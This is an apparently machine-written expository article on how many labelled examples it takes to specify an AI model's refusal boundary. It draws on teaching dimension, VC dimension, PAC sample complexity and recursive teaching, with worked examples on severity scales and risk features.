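# How many examples it takes to specify a refusal boundary

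## What a refusal boundary is and how examples specify it

A refusal boundary divides all the prompts a user could send to an AI system into those it should decline and those it should answer. Developers of language models set such boundaries for requests about topics such as weapons, fraud, self-harm and elections. They write policies in ordinary language, but convey much of the specification to the model through labelled examples, each a prompt with the verdict "refuse" or "answer". Because the examples are finite and the possible prompts are practically endless, many different boundaries fit the same examples. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can infer from data, provides a way to ask how many well-chosen examples it takes to rule out every boundary except the one the developers want.

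Developers convey a refusal boundary by example because, although a reviewer can give a verdict on most prompts, nobody can write those verdicts down as values for billions of weights. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes teachers in much the same position, who know exactly how a model should behave but cannot express that knowledge in the model's parameters. It compares the situation to that of a geologist who can tell igneous from sedimentary rock but cannot put that skill directly into a student's head, and so picks out rock samples to show.

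### A boundary inside a topic

A refusal boundary is a function that labels every possible prompt either "refuse" or "answer". The intended boundary is the function the developers want the model to follow. Two labels are a simplification, since a model can also help with the safe part of a request and withhold the rest, as in OpenAI's safe-completions.

A list of forbidden topics is the simplest kind of boundary, but it is often too coarse. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a civics tutor or public-sector assistant, which may need to refuse requests for propaganda or targeted manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election. Existing classifiers of harmful content do not make this distinction. The elections category of the widely used LlamaGuard-3 covers only "factually incorrect information about electoral systems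 and processes", which leaves out manipulation.

In the paper's notation, Ω is the set of all political prompts, H is the part of Ω that the deployment should refuse, and Ω∖H is the benign remainder. The intended behaviour is T(x) = 1 if the prompt x lies in H, and 0 otherwise. A trained model with parameters θ refuses x with probability B_θ(x). It over-refuses when its refusals spill over from H into Ω∖H, so that it declines prompts it should answer. For the edge of H, written ∂H, López-Ávila and colleagues use boundary pairs, each made of a harmful and a benign prompt that share a topic and differ only in what the user wants done. For example, one prompt might ask for a summary of a candidate's record on immigration, and the other might ask the model to turn that record into messages that frighten one ethnic group. López-Ávila and colleagues treat the location of the boundary as a normative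 choice by whoever deploys the model.

### Rival boundaries and the version space

Examples do their work by eliminating rivals, so the first thing to fix is which rivals there are. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, use the term concept for a function that sorts instances into positive and negative, and concept class for the set of such functions under consideration. For refusals, the concept class is the set of all boundaries the learner might end up with, where "learner" means the model or training procedure that turns examples into a boundary. A boundary is consistent with an example if it gives the prompt the label that the example carries. The boundaries in the class C that are consistent with every example in a dataset D form the version space:

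VS(D) = {c in C : c(x) = y for every example (x, y) in D}.

Suppose a learner could adopt any of four boundaries for political prompts, the last of which is the intended one. The table shows how each boundary classifies three prompts.

| The boundary refuses | Write texts that scare older voters into staying home | What ID do voters need? | How did voters over 65 split last time? |
|---|---|---|---|
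| every political prompt | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| every prompt containing the word "voters" | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| every political prompt that singles out a group of voters | refuse | answer | refuse |
| targeted political manipulation | refuse | answer | answer |

The first prompt, labelled "refuse", eliminates no rivals, because all four boundaries classify it that way. More requests for scare messages, however many, would not eliminate any either. The question about identity documents, labelled "answer", eliminates two rivals, and the question about voters over 65 eliminates the third. The question about voters would have eliminated all three by itself, so one benign prompt is enough to specify this boundary.

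The number of boundaries in a class is one measure of how much the examples must rule out. Another is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of prompts that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose a developer can switch refusal on or off separately for each of twelve topics. The switches can produce any pattern of labels on twelve prompts, one from each topic. Among any thirteen prompts, at least two must share a topic and get the same label, so the VC dimension is 12. The political boundary of López-Ávila and colleagues is outside this class because it gives different labels to prompts on one topic.

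### One cut-off learned in three ways

The number of examples needed also depends on who picks them. In *Learning Binary Relations and Total Orders*, Goldman, Rivest and Schapire (1993) compare sequences of instances chosen by the learner, by a helpful teacher, by an adversary and at random. Three of these methods have clear counterparts in refusal training. Developers can sample prompts at random from user traffic, a curator can choose them, or the learner can select prompts for labeling where its predictions are uncertain (active learning).

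A small example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose 1,000 prompts are ordered from mildest to most severe. Each boundary in the class sets a single cut-off, and the model answers every prompt below it and refuses the rest. There are 1,001 such boundaries, including refusing everything and refusing nothing. The VC dimension is 1, because no cut-off can make the model refuse the milder of two prompts and answer the more severe one.

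**A curator needs two examples.** If the intended cut-off falls at prompt 700, the curator labels prompt 699 "answer" and prompt 700 "refuse". The first label rules out every cut-off at 699 or lower, and the second rules out every cut-off above 700. Only one boundary remains, and any learner that stays consistent with its examples must adopt it. (At either extreme, one example is enough.)

A learner that can choose which prompts to ask about needs at most ten questions. It first asks about prompt 500, in the middle. If the reply is "answer", the cut-off lies higher and 501 of the 1,001 candidates remain. If prompt 750 then gets "refuse", 250 remain, and if prompt 625 gets "answer", 125 remain. Each reply removes about half of the remaining candidates. Ten questions are always enough because 2¹⁰ = 1,024 exceeds 1,001, but nine can fall short because they distinguish at most 2⁹ = 512 candidates.

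**A learner given random examples needs about 300, and they locate the cut-off only approximately and with 95% confidence.** Suppose the learner draws independently and uniformly from the 1,000 prompts, and refuses only prompts at least as harmful as the mildest harmful example it has seen. It never over-refuses, but it wrongly answers the harmful prompts between the true cut-off and that example. Its error rate reaches 1% only if its draws have missed all ten of the prompts just above the cut-off. One draw misses them with probability 0.99, and m draws all miss them with probability 0.99^m, which falls below 5% at m = 299. Lecture notes by Schapire and Palocz (2019), in *COS 511*, use the bound (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm), where ε is the error rate to avoid. That bound gives ln(20)/0.01, or 300 when rounded up.

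The number of examples needed depends slightly on the rule for placing the cut-off. A learner that may put it anywhere between the most severe benign example and the least severe harmful one can err on either side. Schapire and Palocz add the probabilities of the two kinds of error and get (1/ε) ln(2/δ) examples, where ε is the accepted error rate and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For 1% error and 95% confidence, that is 369 examples.

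With a million prompts instead of a thousand, the curator would still need two examples, and the learner that asks questions would need twenty. The random learner would still need about 300 for 1% error, because its count depends on the tolerated error and hardly at all on the number of prompts. Zhu and colleagues find a similar spread for a cut-off on a continuous line, where placing it within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 random examples, around ten questions, or two examples from a teacher. Zhu (2023) notes in *Interactive Machine Learning* that asking questions instead of using random examples typically reduces the number of examples needed this much only for fairly simple classes and under favourable assumptions about labelling noise.

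### The rate for random examples

The calculation for random examples is an instance of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. "Approximately" refers to the error rate ε and "probably" to the failure probability δ. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, defines the sample complexity as the smallest number of random examples with which some learning algorithm can keep its error to ε or less, with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee has to hold for every distribution of prompts and for every boundary in the class that might be the intended one. Hanneke proved that, up to a constant factor, this number is

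(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where d is the VC dimension. Earlier work had shown that any consistent learner gets by with a similar number in which d carries an extra factor of log(1/ε). Hanneke removed that factor with a majority vote among many classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data.

Because its constant is unknown, the formula is better for comparing cases than for calculating how many examples are needed. Halving the tolerated error doubles the number of examples. Raising confidence takes relatively few extra examples. In the severity example, going from 95% to 99.9% raises the number from 300 to about 690. A richer class needs more examples, since the formula uses 12 for twelve independent topics and 1 for the single cut-off.

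Hanneke cites a lower bound with explicit constants of ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) examples, which is 297 at 1% error and 95% confidence. No learner can guarantee that accuracy for every distribution of prompts with fewer examples, so the simple learner's 300 is already close to the best such guarantee. The general bound for finite classes in the notes by Schapire and Palocz is (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε for N boundaries, or 991 examples for the 1,001 cut-offs. It is much looser because it depends only on the number of boundaries and doesn't use the fact that they lie in a line.

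### Low average error and exact identification

The curator's two examples achieve exact identification because the intended boundary is the only one left in the version space. After 300 random examples, about six cut-offs typically still fit, and the learner has probably chosen one that errs on fewer than ten prompts in a thousand. The random learner needs 2,995 draws, about three times the number of prompts, to have a 95% chance of drawing the one prompt that sits at the right cut-off and so choosing that cut-off exactly.

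A better learner would still need most of these examples. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound that applies to every learner. Let p be the probability that a random prompt falls where the two most similar boundaries in the class disagree. Any learner given fewer than 1/(2p) random examples will, for at least one boundary in the class, fail to identify it at least a quarter of the time. Neighbouring cut-offs disagree on one prompt in 1,000, so the threshold is 500 examples. The bound holds because a learner cannot distinguish two boundaries if its sample contains no prompt on which they disagree.

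The threshold is far higher in larger prompt spaces. Suppose that 100 yes-or-no features describe each prompt and all combinations are equally likely. György and colleagues show that a learner then needs on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ random examples, or about 10³⁰, to reliably distinguish a boundary that refuses nothing from one that refuses a single exact combination. Random sampling can also require a very large number of examples when both labels are common. In their second construction, two rules each give the positive label to about half of all inputs and differ only where two 50-digit binary numbers are equal, and telling them apart takes about 2⁵⁰ random examples. In either case, a curator who knows about the rival rule can rule it out with one example on which the two rules differ.

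Average error is a fair measure of success as long as the prompts in use resemble the prompts in training. But users choose their own prompts, and one who wants a forbidden answer can keep rewording a request until the model answers. In the severity example, a model with an error rate just under 1% may answer the nine mildest harmful prompts. A user who finds one of them and sends only that prompt gets an error rate of 100%. György and colleagues define exact learning by the loss on the worst input, which they point out equals the worst average loss over all possible distributions of inputs. For a refusal boundary, that means measuring performance against the users who are best at finding the mistakes.

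Their argument concerns deductive reasoning, where a well-formed problem has a definite set of correct answers. Refusals fit this standard less well because reviewers disagree about many prompts near the boundary, and a model cannot match a boundary exactly where nobody has settled it. Goldman and Kearns mention a weaker goal, in which the examples need to rule out only concepts that are not close to the target. A developer who adopts this goal for refusals has to decide what "close" means. The frequency of errors alone is a poor measure, since one answered request for a nerve agent recipe may matter more than a hundred needless refusals.

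### Why the concept class has to come first

A finite dataset specifies a boundary only relative to a concept class. The two examples at prompts 699 and 700 determine the labels of the other 998 prompts because the class contains only cut-offs. If the learner could adopt any division of the 1,000 prompts, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible boundaries, and each label would eliminate half of those remaining. After 999 labels, two boundaries would be left, differing only in whether the last prompt is refused or answered. Examples would therefore have to cover every prompt, whoever chose them. This is the classic reason a learner must favour some generalisations over others before it sees any data, which is the theme of *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (Mitchell, 1980).

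Small additions to a class can also undo a specification, even when the data stay the same. In the political example, one benign question singled out the intended boundary. If the four candidates are joined by "refuse nothing", that question is no longer enough, because the new boundary also allows an answer to it, and the curator now needs a harmful example. If "refuse every request to write a text message" is added, two boundaries fit all three examples in the table.

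The intended boundary may also lie outside the class, as the political one does for a learner that can only answer or refuse whole topics. If 30% of political prompts ask for manipulation, such a learner does best by answering all political prompts, and it will be wrong on 30% of them however many examples it receives. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem when every prompt has one fixed label. The goal becomes an error rate within ε of that of the best boundary in the class. Without assumptions about the labels, the classical guarantee needs a number of examples proportional to d/ε². For ε = 1%, the factor 1/ε² is 10,000, where the earlier formula had a factor of 100.

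Fixed labels reduce the number of examples needed if the class has a finite diameter K, the largest number of prompts on which two of its boundaries disagree. The number of examples then grows roughly as K^(1/3)/ε, with a further dependence on d and δ. For the 1,000 severity prompts K is 1,000, so an intended boundary outside the class multiplies the number of examples needed by about ten, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ben-David and colleagues reach this rate with a learner that memorises the labels it has seen and uses a well-fitting boundary from the class for other prompts. Over the open-ended space of natural-language prompts, two topic-level boundaries can disagree on infinitely many prompts, and the number of examples again grows as 1/ε².

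## Teaching sets: the fewest examples that single out one boundary

Suppose a curator knows which boundaries the learner could adopt, and the intended boundary is one of them. The smallest number of examples that specifies it is then a definite quantity. A teaching set for a boundary c in a class C is a set of labelled examples that c fits and no other boundary in C fits. In terms of version spaces, D is a teaching set for c if VS(D) = {c}. Shinohara and Miyano (1990), in *Teachability in Computational Learning*, called such a set a key, and Goldman and Kearns arrived at the same idea independently. The specification number of c, a term that Anthony, Brightwell and colleagues (1992) introduced in *On Exact Specification by Examples*, is the size of its smallest teaching set. The teaching dimension of the class is the specification number of its hardest boundary:

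TD(C) = max over c in C of min { |D| : VS(D) = {c} }.

Specification numbers can differ widely within one class. *A Labelled Sample Compression Scheme of Size at Most Quadratic* (Mansouri and Zilles, 2022) gives a class of 13 concepts on five instances. One concept needs a single example and another needs all five, so the teaching dimension is 5. Developers who already know which boundary they want need only as many examples as its specification number, whereas the teaching dimension is enough for any boundary in the class.

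Both definitions require the examples to identify the boundary for every learner consistent with them. Shinohara and Miyano also consider a weaker requirement, under which only one learner, built for the purpose, has to recover the boundary. The curator and that learner can then number the boundaries in advance and use two agreed prompts as the binary digits 0 and 1, so that a sequence of eight examples can specify any one of 256 boundaries, whatever the labels are. Goldman and Kearns treat such codes as collusion and rule them out. A fine-tuning run has no code agreed in advance, so the stricter requirement is the relevant one for refusals.

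### One prompt for every rival

For each rival r of the intended boundary c, let Δ(r) be the set of prompts on which the two disagree:

Δ(r) = {x : r(x) ≠ c(x)}.

An example rules out r exactly when its prompt lies in Δ(r). A teaching set therefore has to include at least one prompt from every disagreement set. Mathematicians call such a set a hitting set, so the smallest teaching set is a minimum hitting set. In the political example, the question about how voters over 65 split lies in the disagreement sets of all three rivals, so one label was enough. A class of N + 1 boundaries never needs more than N examples, because the curator can use one example to rule out each rival.

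Goldman and Kearns describe the same problem as set cover, where each prompt covers the rivals it rules out and the curator wants to cover all of them with few prompts. The standard method is greedy:

1. For every available prompt, count how many surviving rivals its correct label would rule out.
2. Add the prompt with the highest count to the teaching set.
3. Remove the rivals it rules out, and repeat until none survive.

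If the smallest teaching set has k prompts and there are N rivals to rule out, the greedy method needs at most k ln N examples, rounded up. Those k prompts together rule out every rival, so in each round at least one of them rules out 1/k or more of the rivals still left, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After t rounds at most N(1 − 1/k)^t rivals are left, which is less than N·e^(−t/k). That bound falls to one when t reaches k ln N, so no rivals are left by then. Shinohara and Miyano give a guarantee of this logarithmic form, with a running time proportional to the number of prompts times the number of boundaries.

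The greedy method can miss the smallest set even in tiny cases. Suppose there are six rivals. Prompt P rules out rivals 1, 2 and 3, prompt Q rules out 4, 5 and 6, and prompt R rules out 2, 3, 4 and 5. The greedy method takes R first because it rules out the most rivals. It then needs P for rival 1 and Q for rival 6, so it uses three examples when P and Q alone would be enough. A final pass that drops redundant examples would remove R in this case, but it does not always recover the minimum.

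Finding the smallest teaching set is hard in general. Shinohara and Miyano proved that deciding whether a teaching set of a given size exists is NP-complete, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. In their proof, the intended boundary refuses nothing, so each rival's disagreement set is the set of prompts that the rival refuses. Those sets can be anything, so the curator's problem includes every instance of the hitting-set problem. Goldman and Kearns add that the problem stays NP-hard even if no prompt is refused by more than three boundaries in the class.

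These results assume that someone can list every boundary in the class, which is rarely possible for refusals because even ten yes/no features allow 2¹⁰²⁴ boundaries. A curator has to use the structure of the class instead, and that does not always help. For example, when a rule refuses only if two weighted risk scores both pass their cut-offs, even computing the size of the smallest teaching set is NP-hard.

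With infinitely many prompts, a finite teaching set may not exist. *Classifying the Arithmetical Complexity of Teaching Models* (Beros, Gao and Zilles, 2016) therefore defines the teaching dimension of an infinite class as a supremum, which can be infinite. *Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) shows how to turn any computer program into a class whose teaching dimension is finite exactly when the program halts. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, so none can decide whether an arbitrary class is teachable with finitely many examples. A model with a fixed number of finite-precision weights and a limit on prompt length can produce only finitely many boundaries, so a finite teaching set always exists, though it may be far too large to use.

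### Four risk features

The structure of a class can make the answer easy to find by hand. Suppose the learner sees four yes/no features in a prompt:

- A: it asks for step-by-step instructions.
- B: it names a real person as the target.
- C: it asks how to avoid detection.
- D: it asks for a method that works at large scale.

There are 16 types of prompt, from those with no feature to ABCD, which has all four. The intended boundary refuses a prompt when at least two features are present. All prompts of one type get the same label, so one example per type is always enough. (This holds only if the learner really does classify by these features. A model that also reacts to, say, the language of the prompt has more types to distinguish.)

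**If the learner could adopt any boundary, the curator needs 16 examples.** The 16 types can be labeled in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways. For each type, one of these labelings differs from the intended boundary only on that type, so only an example of that type can rule it out. Anthony (2026), in *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions*, calls a point essential if changing its label alone gives another member of the class. Every teaching set must contain all the essential points, and here all 16 types are essential.

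**If the boundary must be monotone, ten examples suffice.** A boundary is monotone if adding a risk feature never turns a refusal into an answer, and 168 boundaries meet this condition. The curator labels the six types with exactly two features "refuse" and the four types with exactly one feature "answer". Every type with three or four features contains one of the refused pairs, so the learner must refuse it too. The learner must answer the type with no features, because refusing it would mean refusing the one-feature types as well.

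The curator needs all ten examples. If the curator omits AB, the remaining examples also fit a rival boundary that answers AB and otherwise matches the intended one. This rival is still monotone because it answers every type below AB. Similarly, if the curator omits A, a rival that refuses A also fits the remaining examples. Anthony proves that the smallest teaching set in a monotone class always consists of the mildest refused types, which would be answered if any feature were removed, and the riskiest answered types, which would be refused if any feature were added.

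More extreme prompts add nothing further. A monotone rival that answers ABC must also answer AB, so labelling AB rules out every rival that labelling ABC would, and more. The greedy method therefore picks exactly the ten borderline types. Its general guarantee is much weaker, since k ln N with k = 10 and N = 167 allows 52 examples, more than three times the number of types.

**If the learner only chooses how many features to require, two examples are enough.** The class then has six boundaries, which require at least 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 features. (Requiring five means refusing nothing.) As on the severity scale, there is a single cut-off, so one refused type with two features and one answered type with one feature identify it. One example is too few because the boundary that requires one feature differs from the intended boundary only on the four types with one feature, and the boundary that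 requires three differs only on the six types with two. The curator may take any type from each group, so there are 24 two-example teaching sets, and no type is essential.

An intermediate class of boundaries shows how many more examples the learner needs when it doesn't know which features count. Suppose the rule is to refuse when at least k of the features that count are present, and the learner knows neither k nor which features count. This gives 34 possible boundaries, including "refuse everything" and "refuse nothing". Four examples are enough to single out the boundary that refuses when at least two of the four features are present: answer A, answer B, refuse AB and refuse CD. If k were 1, answering A and B would mean that neither feature counts, so AB would be answered too. Therefore k is at least 2, and refusing AB means that both features count and k is exactly 2. Refusing CD then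 means that C and D also count.

Four examples is also the minimum. Four rivals each ignore one feature and still require two of the others. Only two-feature types can rule these out, and each type rules out only two of them, so at least two such types are needed. Another four rivals refuse when at least one of three chosen features is present. Only one-feature types can rule these out, and each type rules out only three of them, so at least two of these types are needed as well. Shinohara and Miyano give a general construction for this kind of rule that uses at most 2n examples for n features, or eight here.

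The number of examples needed depends as much on the intended boundary as on the class. In the monotone class, "refuse only when A and B are both present" needs three examples: refuse AB, answer ACD and answer BCD. Refusing AB implies refusing every type that contains both features. Answering ACD implies answering every type that lacks B, and answering BCD implies the same for every type that lacks A. Each of the three is borderline in the sense above, so none can be dropped. The two-feature rule needs ten examples against the same 168 rivals, while this one needs only three because one label can settle many more types.

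Adding features to the description widens this gap. "Refuse when at least k of n features are present" has C(n, k) mildest refused types and C(n, k − 1) riskiest answered types, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. Singling out this rule in the monotone class therefore takes C(n + 1, k) examples. With ten features, requiring two takes 55 examples and requiring five takes 462. "Refuse only when A and B are both present" still takes three, because the curator makes all the other features absent in the refused example and present in the two answered ones.

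A monotone boundary that depends on all n of its features takes at least n + 1 examples to specify, a known result restated in *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* (Lozin, Razgon and colleagues, 2018). The paper proves that nested rules, and only those, reach this minimum. A nested rule checks one feature at a time, and each feature either settles the verdict or leaves it to the remaining features. For example, the rule "refuse if A is present, or if B is present together with C or D" has four features and needs five examples: refuse A, BC and BD, and answer B and CD.

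### Ranges, conjunctions and lists

Goldman and Kearns counted the examples needed for several other kinds of rule that have counterparts in refusal policies. An interval rule refuses when a number lies within a range, for instance when a user asking for dating advice gives an age from 13 to 17. Specifying this rule takes four examples, with refusals at 13 and 17 and answers at 12 and 18, because each of its two cut-offs needs two examples, as the single cut-off on the severity scale does.

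With d numerical scales, the interval becomes a box, and the model refuses a prompt when every number lies in its own range. The teaching dimension is 2d + 2, which grows more slowly than two examples per cut-off. The curator needs only two refused examples, at opposite corners of the box, to show that it extends at least that far. Each of the 2d faces also needs an answered example just outside it, because no single answered example can rule out outward shifts in two different faces. A rule on three scales takes eight examples, six of them answered.

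A conjunction refuses only when all the features on some list are present. If r of the n features are on the list, the specification number within the class of conjunctions is r + 1, or n if the list contains every feature. For "A and B" that is three, the same number as in the monotone class, but the examples can be easier. Goldman and Kearns start with the refused prompt AB and remove one listed feature at a time, which gives the answered prompts A and B. These three labels single out "A and B" among conjunctions, but not in the monotone class, where the rule "refuse when any two features are present" also fits them. There the curator has to use ACD and BCD as the answered prompts, even though each has three risk features. Conjunctions that can also require a feature to be absent need one more example.

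Policies often forbid several combinations, such as "A with B, or C with D". Goldman and Kearns teach each combination separately, which takes at most ℓ + k examples for k combinations with ℓ features in total. This policy takes six examples, with AB and CD refused and each of the four features answered on its own. The method works only if the learner knows k. Otherwise the learner could add AC to the forbidden combinations without contradicting any example, and Goldman and Kearns point out that the teacher cannot enforce an upper limit on the number of combinations. If the learner knows only that the rule is monotone, six examples are still enough, but the four answered ones have to be AC, AD, BC and BD.

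Ordered rules also suit policies with exceptions. A decision list checks features in a fixed order and applies the verdict for the first one present, for example "if the prompt is fiction, answer; otherwise, if it asks for instructions, refuse". For a list over n features, n examples with one feature each show the separate verdicts, and at most n − 1 more show which feature takes priority when verdicts conflict. Goldman and Kearns prove that the teaching dimension lies between n and 2n − 1, so a list over four features needs at most seven examples.

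### Weighted risk scores

A linear threshold rule gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features present and refuses when the total reaches a cut-off. Weights may be negative, so a feature can make refusal less likely. There are 1,882 such rules on four features.

Martin Anthony, Graham Brightwell and John Shawe-Taylor established the main facts about the specification numbers of linear threshold rules in 1995, and Anthony's later paper restates them. Every linear threshold rule on n features needs at least n + 1 examples, a bound from Hu's 1965 work on threshold logic. Nested rules that use all the features need exactly n + 1. The essential types, which every teaching set must include, always form a teaching set themselves, so the smallest teaching set is unique.

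Anthony also shows how to find that set. A type is essential if some choice of weights puts it exactly at the cut-off while every other type stays strictly on its correct side. For four features, a curator can check this with 16 linear programs of 15 inequalities each. The number of inequalities doubles with every added feature, so the method is practical only for short feature lists.

The table compares the specification numbers of five boundaries on the four features in three classes.

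| The boundary refuses | Any boundary (65,536) | Monotone (168) | Linear threshold (1,882) |
|---|---|---|---|
| two or more features | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| A and B together | 16 | 3 | 12 |
| A, or B with C or D | 16 | 5 | 5 |
| A with B or C, or B, C and D together | 16 | 7 | 5 |
| nothing | 16 | 1 | 16 |

The number of examples needed for "A and B together" rises from 3 to 12 because of C and D, which don't affect the rule. A monotone learner cannot treat C as a reason to answer, but a linear threshold learner can give C and D small weights of either sign. With weights of 1 for A and B, 0.1 for C and D, and a cut-off of 2.05, the learner answers AB but still refuses ABC, ABD and ABCD, so it differs from the intended boundary only on AB. For each of the 12 types that contain A or B, similar weights give a boundary that differs only on that type, so all 12 are essential. Each further irrelevant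 feature doubles the number, so the same rule among ten features needs 768 examples. If the curator knows that no weight is negative, three examples are enough again. In 1992, Anthony and colleagues gave tight upper and lower bounds on the specification numbers of rules with redundant features.

In the fourth row of the table, by contrast, a learner that adds up weights needs fewer examples than one that works in the monotone class. In the monotone class, this rule has seven borderline types: AB, AC and BCD are refused, and AD, BC, BD and CD are answered. The learner that adds up weights can work out two of these from the other five. AB and CD together contain the same features as AD and BC together, so the two pairs have the same total weight. If the model answers AD and BC, that total is less than twice the cut-off. AB reaches the cut-off on its own, so CD must fall below it and be answered.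 The same reasoning, with AC in place of AB, shows that BD must also be answered.

This rule disproves a conjecture in the 1995 paper that only nested rules reach the minimum of n + 1 examples. It is not nested, yet it needs only five examples for n = 4. It is the smallest case of a construction in *Specifying a positive threshold function via extremal points* (Lozin, Razgon and colleagues, 2017), which gives such rules for every n from 4 upwards.

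At the other extreme, the rule that refuses nothing takes all 16 examples to specify in the linear threshold class, because for each type, some choice of weights refuses only that type. The teaching dimension of the class is therefore 2ⁿ, or 1,024 for ten features. Most rules need far fewer examples. Anthony proves that the average specification number over the class is at most 2n, or 20 for ten features, which improves on the 1995 paper's bound of n². That average gives every rule equal weight, and a developer who wants a rule that ignores most of the features will probably need many more examples than that.

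### Teaching dimension and VC dimension

The VC dimension governs how many random examples a learner needs, but it doesn't determine how many a curator needs to choose. The teaching dimension can be larger or smaller than the VC dimension.

For monotone boundaries on four features, the teaching dimension is 10 and the VC dimension is 6. Monotone boundaries can label the six two-feature types in every possible way, since none of these types contains another. Any larger set of types includes one that contains another, and monotonicity forbids refusing the smaller and answering the larger. The two-feature rule needs ten examples to teach, and no monotone boundary needs more. Adding an imaginary fifth feature to each of the riskiest answered types gives a teaching set in which no type contains another, and by Sperner's theorem such a family of subsets of five features has at most ten members.

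The gap between the VC dimension and the teaching dimension can be much wider. Linear threshold rules on ten features have a VC dimension of 11 and a teaching dimension of 1,024. In the most extreme case, where each rival boundary differs from the intended one on a single case, the VC dimension is 1 and the curator needs an example for every such case.

Goldman and Kearns also construct a class whose teaching dimension is lower than its VC dimension. A version for refusals has 20 prompts and 16 candidate policies, numbered 0 to 15. Each policy has one signature prompt that it refuses and the other 15 policies answer. Its refusals and answers on the remaining four prompts give its number in binary. These four prompts can receive all 16 patterns of labels, so the VC dimension is at least 4. It can't be 5, because five prompts have 32 possible patterns and there are only 16 policies. A curator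 can still specify any policy with one example, its signature prompt labeled "refuse". With a million policies, the VC dimension would be about 20 and the teaching dimension still 1. The ratio of VC dimension to teaching dimension can't be larger for a given number of policies, because the VC dimension of a finite class never exceeds the base-2 logarithm of the number of policies in it.

The VC dimension does limit how many examples it takes to specify the easiest boundary in a class. For a class of VC dimension d, the best known upper bound on this number grows as d², and a bound proportional to d is conjectured but unproven. The proofs so far use a greedy method that repeatedly adds the group of labelled examples that shrinks the class most, until only one boundary is left. In *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions*, Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy (2025) prove lower bounds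 for this method when the groups contain up to a small constant fraction of d examples, and suggest that a proof of the conjecture may have to consider interactions among larger groups. A curator can't accept whichever boundary the method leaves, because the developers have already chosen one.

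## How a learner's default assumptions change the count

Suppose a learner faces 1,000 prompts and could adopt any of 1,001 boundaries. One boundary refuses nothing, and each of the others refuses a different single prompt. Specifying the boundary that refuses only prompt 437 takes one example, prompt 437 labelled "refuse", because no other boundary refuses it. Specifying the boundary that refuses nothing takes 1,000 examples, because each other boundary differs from it on only one prompt. After 999 "answer" labels, the boundary that refuses the remaining prompt still fits. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) gives the same calculation for any number of prompts. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (Moran, Shpilka and colleagues, 2015) calls this class "a fairly simple concept class that has the maximum possible complexity".

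The curator needs 1,000 examples to specify the boundary that refuses nothing, because the examples have to work for every consistent learner, however odd its guesses about unlabelled prompts. A learner that answers by default adopts a boundary that refuses as little as its examples allow. It refuses nothing before it has seen any examples, so the curator needs none. Every other boundary in the class still takes one example. A learner with the opposite tendency adopts a boundary with an exception as long as one fits, so it needs all 1,000 labels before it refuses nothing.

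### Answering by default and refusing by default

A preference is an order on the boundaries that determines which one the learner adopts when several are consistent with the examples. A learner that answers by default ranks a boundary above any other that refuses all the same prompts and more. *RTD-Conjecture and Concept Classes Induced by Graphs* (Simon, 2025) calls these subset preferences, and uses the fact that a teacher can then convey any boundary by labelling everything it refuses. For a learner that refuses by default, the order is reversed, and the teacher needs to label only the prompts to answer. Shorter lists are often enough because of the structure of the class of boundaries.

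The table gives the smallest number of examples for five boundaries, most of them from earlier sections.

| Intended boundary | Concept class | No known default | Answers by default | Refuses by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refuse nothing | at most one refusal in 1,000 prompts | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| refuse from prompt 700 upwards | cut-offs on the severity scale | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| refuse two or more of four risk features | monotone | 10 | 6 | 4 |
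| refuse A and B together | monotone | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| refuse ten particular prompts | any boundary on 1,000 prompts | 1,000 | 10 | 990 |

In the third row, a learner that answers by default needs only the six refusals of types with exactly two features, because it refuses only what those examples require. A learner that refuses by default needs only the four answers to types with one feature. In all five rows, the numbers for the two defaults add up to the number for a learner with no default, but this does not hold in general. The boundary that refuses only prompt 437 takes one example under either default.

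The better default depends on the product, as the last row shows. A general assistant that should refuse 10 prompts in 1,000 needs 10 examples if it answers by default and 990 if it refuses by default. For a bank's customer-service bot that should answer ten kinds of question and decline everything else, the numbers are reversed.

A curator who relies on a learner's default can guess that default wrong. The six refused types in the third row fit "refuse everything" as well as the intended rule, so a learner that refuses by default would decline every prompt after seeing them. Adding the other four examples, for the full set of ten, gives the right boundary under either default. Existing tendencies may also help explain why a single safety example has restored refusals in some fine-tuned models, which a later section examines.

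### Recursive teaching

A suitable order can also come from the class itself. In recursive teaching, which Sandra Zilles and colleagues introduced in 2011, the teacher sorts the boundaries into layers:

1. Find the boundaries with the lowest specification number in the class, and set them aside.
2. Recalculate the specification numbers among the boundaries that remain, and set aside the easiest of those.
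3. Repeat until no boundaries remain.

The recursive teaching dimension (RTD) is the largest specification number at which any layer leaves. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes*, write the successive classes as C₀ = C, C₁, C₂ and so on, which gives

RTD(C) = max over t of min { TD(c, Cₜ) : c in Cₜ },

where TD(c, Cₜ) is the specification number of c among the boundaries in Cₜ. A boundary's examples have to rule out only rivals in its own layer and later ones. The learner therefore adopts the consistent boundary that comes latest in the order.

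In the single-exception class, the 1,000 boundaries with an exception are removed first because each takes only one example to specify. "Refuse nothing", which was the hardest boundary to specify, is then the only one left, so it becomes the default and takes no examples. The RTD is therefore 1.

*The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* does the same calculation and also uses the class of all sets with at most three elements.

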